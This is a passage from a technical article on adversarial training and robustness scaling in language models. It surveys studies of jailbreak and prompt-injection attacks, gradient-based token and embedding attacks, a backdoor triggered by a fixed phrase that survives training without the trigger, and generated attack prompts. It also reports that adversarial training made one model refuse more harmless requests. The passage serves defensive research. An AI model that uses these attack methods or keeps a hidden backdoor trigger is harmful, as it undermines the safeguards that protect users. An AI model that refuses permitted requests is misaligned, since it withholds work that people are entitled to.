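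Attacked text also takes far more compute to produce than attacked images. For an image, one gradient shows which way to change every pixel value. For text, a gradient only suggests promising replacements, so the attack must run the model on many of them to find the best. Gong, Liu and Wang (2026) estimated in *LocalAlign* that searching for injected instructions this way would increase training compute by more than four orders of magnitude. Attacking the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, takes less compute. Embeddings can be changed gradually, so the attack works much like PGD, although the result no longer corresponds to any real text.

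Most studies of language models report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that a model gets wrong after an attack, so robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate. For example, WRN-94-16 has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which gives an attack success rate of 21.3%.

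For a model that writes free text, the attack success rate also depends on how the answers are judged, so rates from different papers are rarely comparable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The average success rate was 96.0% when they searched the answers for keywords and 2.7% when another language model graded them.

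### Size without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, avoided most of this problem by studying mainly classifiers. They used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters after conversion to classifiers, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models learned six tasks from 20,000 examples each:

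- recognising spam emails
- recognising positive film reviews
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- comparing the lengths of two words

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task.

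Qwen2.5 gave similarly mixed results on classification. When the task was to refuse harmful questions, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues think the difference arose because these versions had already had safety training.

Later measurements also indicate that size alone does not make a model robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models, which score the quality of answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found that the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed for one gradient-based attack about twentyfold, mostly because each query to the larger model takes roughly 14 times as much compute. Another type of attack still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger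 model, compared with 99% against the smaller.

### Adversarial training in rounds

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they altered 200 training examples to try to fool the current model and added the results to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered. Sampling from the pool favoured recent attacks and those that caused a high loss. The researchers increased the attack from 8 search steps in early rounds to 64 in late ones, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped succeeding.

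Nearly all the compute goes into searching for adversarial text. Each step tests 128 candidate changes and takes about 130 forward passes, so a 64-step attack takes about 8,300, compared with 20 for PGD on CIFAR-10. Reusing calculations for the unchanged part of the text narrows this gap, but it remains large.

The smallest models were trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, to keep compute roughly similar across sizes. A 60-round run produces 12,000 attacked examples and uses each about four times on average. As with images, the number of unique text examples therefore differs from the number seen in training, counting repeats.

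On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given attack success rate, but they used more FLOPs in total because each round took more compute.

Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed. During training, the attack text always came at the end of the input. When Howe and colleagues inserted it 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attack text at the beginning. Comparing models only by the compute they need to resist the training attack leaves out this advantage of size.

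### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from compute

More compute helps both attackers and defenders. In spam classification, an attack using 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute succeeded about 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training with 0.001% of pretraining compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate. At every model size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training raised this amount by less than a factor of two. If both sides double their compute, the attack success rate therefore goes up.

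This comparison concerns growth rates, not total compute. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs the measured compute for every input. Larger models also started from a better position, since attacking them took more compute for the same defense compute when both are expressed as shares of pretraining compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. This extrapolates beyond the models they tested and assumes that attackers don't find more efficient methods. Defenders could improve too, for example by attacking embeddings during training instead of searching over tokens.

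### How defense compute grows with model size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Jeremy Canale used the released Pythia data to measure how much adversarial training models of different sizes need. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10% under a 128-step attack, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. On the spam task, all 16 runs reached it, two for each of eight sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The compute they needed, including the search for attacks, followed

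defense compute ∝ N^0.60

Suppose that pretraining a model takes 10²¹ FLOPs and defending it takes 10¹⁸, or 0.1% as much. Pretraining a model ten times as large on the same amount of text takes 10²² FLOPs. Defending the larger model takes 10^0.60, or about four, times as much compute as before, or 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so defense compute falls from 0.1% to 0.04% of pretraining compute. With an exponent of 1 the percentage would stay the same, and with a higher exponent it would grow.

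Across the Pythia models, adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This is consistent with the finding that larger models are less compute-efficient, because that finding compares absolute amounts of compute rather than shares of pretraining compute.

The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, so a model ten times larger needs 2.6 to 6 times the defense compute. A stricter interval, adjusted for the eight analyses run, is 0.30 to 0.89. Canale counted an exponent as clearly below 1 only if the whole stricter interval was below 0.9.

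| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Strict interval | Clearly below 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Yes |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | Yes |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | Yes |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | No |

The other four analyses covered the same tasks after training with a weaker attack, which tries random tokens without using gradients. None of those models reached the target. The stronger test attack's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%, so no exponent could be fitted. More rounds might have helped, but within these runs extra compute did not make up for weak training examples.

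The exponent of 0.60 may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. Small models had more rounds and a slower increase in attack strength, which probably raised the compute they needed. The four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, give an exponent of 0.25, but the interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to show whether 0.60 is too low.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also reports a pilot study that used one recipe to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct unwanted behaviour, without attacking their inputs. The compute exponent was −0.05 for false answers, 0.48 for answers expressing goals such as seeking power, and 0.89 for agreeing with whatever view the user had stated (strict interval 0.52 to 1.27). These differences make it unlikely that a single exponent applies to all kinds of safety training.

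The pilot's clearest failure involved a backdoor, a fixed reply that the model had learned to give after a trigger phrase. Including the trigger in the training examples mattered far more than increasing their number. At every model size tested, 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger were enough to remove the backdoor, but at four of the five sizes it remained after 4,096 examples without the trigger.

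### Generated prompts

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) also aimed for coverage in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, so they generated their training prompts with a diffusion language model. Such a model can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can take a harmful answer and produce prompts that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, tested them on the model they wanted to defend and kept the 16 that worked best. During training, they also attacked the embeddings of each prompt, with 20 gradient steps for Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

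They varied the number of different prompts per behaviour while keeping the number of training updates the same. Going from 1 prompt to 16 cut the success rate of their strongest attack on Llama3-8B from 54% to 22%. The setup resembles the CIFAR-10 experiments in which the pool of images grew but the length of training did not. The result shows that variety helps at a fixed volume of training. They did not lengthen training with a fixed set of prompts, so the experiment can't show whether variety or volume matters more.

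The quality of the prompts mattered at least as much as their number. With the 16 best prompts per behaviour, the model resisted 78% of attacks. With the 16 worst, which failed to get a harmful answer even from the undefended model, it resisted 39%. With one good prompt per behaviour, it resisted 46%. The count of training updates excludes the compute used to find good prompts, and about 100,000 generated prompts yielded a training set of only 1,600.

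The next table separates the effect of the generated prompts from that of the embedding attack. The random attack makes many random changes to the spelling and word order of a prompt. In the last column, a behaviour counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeds.

| Training of Llama3-8B | Success of diffusion-generated prompts (%) | Success of the random attack (%) | Success of any attack (%) |
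|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Embedding attack on a fixed set of prompts | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 23 | 88 | 88 |
| Generated prompts and embedding attack | 32 | 0 | 36 |

Neither part is enough alone. The generated prompts mainly helped against an attack that uses the same kind of generator. A gradient-based search over tokens succeeded more often with generated prompts (8%) than without them (4%). The test covered different behaviours from those in training, but some of the gain may be specific to this generator, much as networks trained on BigGAN images did best on other BigGAN images. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the generated prompts lowered the success rates of other attacks too.

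Adversarial training also made the models less useful. Llama3-8B originally answered 66% of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, but only 46% after training with both methods. Training with embedding attacks on the fixed prompts had the same effect, so the generated prompts were not the cause.

Hu and colleagues also proved a bound similar to the one for generated images. If the loss under attack never exceeds M in size, and the generated and real prompts for a given answer differ by at most ε on average in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), then

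| loss on real prompts − loss on generated prompts | ≤ 2Mε

More generated prompts bring the training set closer to the generator's distribution, but only a better generator reduces ε.

### Other measurements of data and size

Other studies also find that variety helps and that extra examples bring diminishing returns. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model's own harmful answers as examples of what to avoid. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 36% after training on independently sampled answers, and to 24% after training on answers sampled to be more varied. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that a quarter to a half of the available jailbreak examples usually worked about as well as the full set.

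Examples close to the correct answer may also be especially valuable. Gong and colleagues had a language model write injected instructions whose answers are wrong but plausible, such as "False" where the right answer is "True". This takes one generation step per example, with no search for attack text. On one question-answering dataset, attacks succeeded 7% of the time against models trained on these examples, compared with 45% for an earlier defense trained on answers unrelated to the question.

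The closest parallel to varying model size and data volume separately is *Constitutional Classifiers*, from the AI company Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on synthetic examples to block harmful requests and answers. They trained five sizes of model on the same data, then one model on different amounts of data. Filters caught more jailbreaks when they were larger, when they had more training data, and when a wider range of transformations was applied to the training text. Since the researchers varied one factor at a time, the results don't show how to divide a compute budget between model size and data.

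Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling curves for search models in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*. These models match queries to documents by turning both into lists of numbers. Loss followed power laws in both model size and data, across 0.5 to 87 million parameters and 30,000 to 480,000 training pairs. The curves for robustness to attacks were noisy without adversarial training. Robustness in general depended more on data, while ordinary search quality depended more on model size. All models trained for 10,000 steps regardless of dataset size, so the data exponent describes the effect of more varied data at a fixed length of training. It is not equivalent to the exponent for D on CIFAR-10, where more images also meant more compute.

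### Comparison with images

| | CIFAR-10 scaling study | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| N | Parameters of a network trained from scratch | Parameters of a pretrained model |
| D | Images processed, nearly all seen once | Attacked or generated examples processed, often several times each |
| Size of the training set | 5 to 100 million images | Usually thousands of examples |
| Attack during training | 10 gradient steps on pixels | Gradient steps on embeddings, or a search over tokens |
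| Attacker's limit | 8/255 per pixel value | Varies by study |

Recent work on adversarial training for language models typically uses few examples. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) used 125 updates of 8 attacked prompts each, or 1,000 in total. *SecPO* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, used 19,157 training pairs for a 27-billion-parameter model. Pretraining has already taught these models how language works, so adversarial training only has to change how they respond to certain inputs.

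For both images and text, more varied training examples help at a fixed length of training, poor examples limit what extra training can achieve, and larger models need fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness.

The best use of compute differs between the Pythia models and the CIFAR-10 networks, however. On spam, the number of training examples needed fell with model size N as N^(−0.42), so a model ten times as large needed about 38% as many. To break even on compute, it could have used only 10% as many, even with no more attack steps per example. In the CIFAR-10 formula, the break-even point is the best balance of model size and data, and a network below that size takes more compute to reach the same loss. The Pythia models showed no such point. The smallest one that could do the task took the least compute to defend, even before counting pretraining. People choose larger language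 models mainly for their other abilities, and then have to defend a model of that size.

The CIFAR-10 exponents, 0.48 for model size and 0.52 for images seen, can't be applied to language models. They describe how the best value of each quantity grows with the compute budget, whereas the language-model exponent of 0.60 describes how the compute needed to reach a fixed target grows with model size. The CIFAR-10 compute rule also assumes a fixed attack. In the Pythia experiments, the attack became up to eight times as long during training, and an example from a late round took far more compute than one from an early round.

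Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is a fairly stable quantity to fit because PGD soon comes close to the worst change it can find within the perturbation limit. But attack success against the language models that Howe and colleagues tested kept rising as the attacker used more compute. A scaling law for text would therefore need the attacker's compute as a third variable, alongside model size and data.
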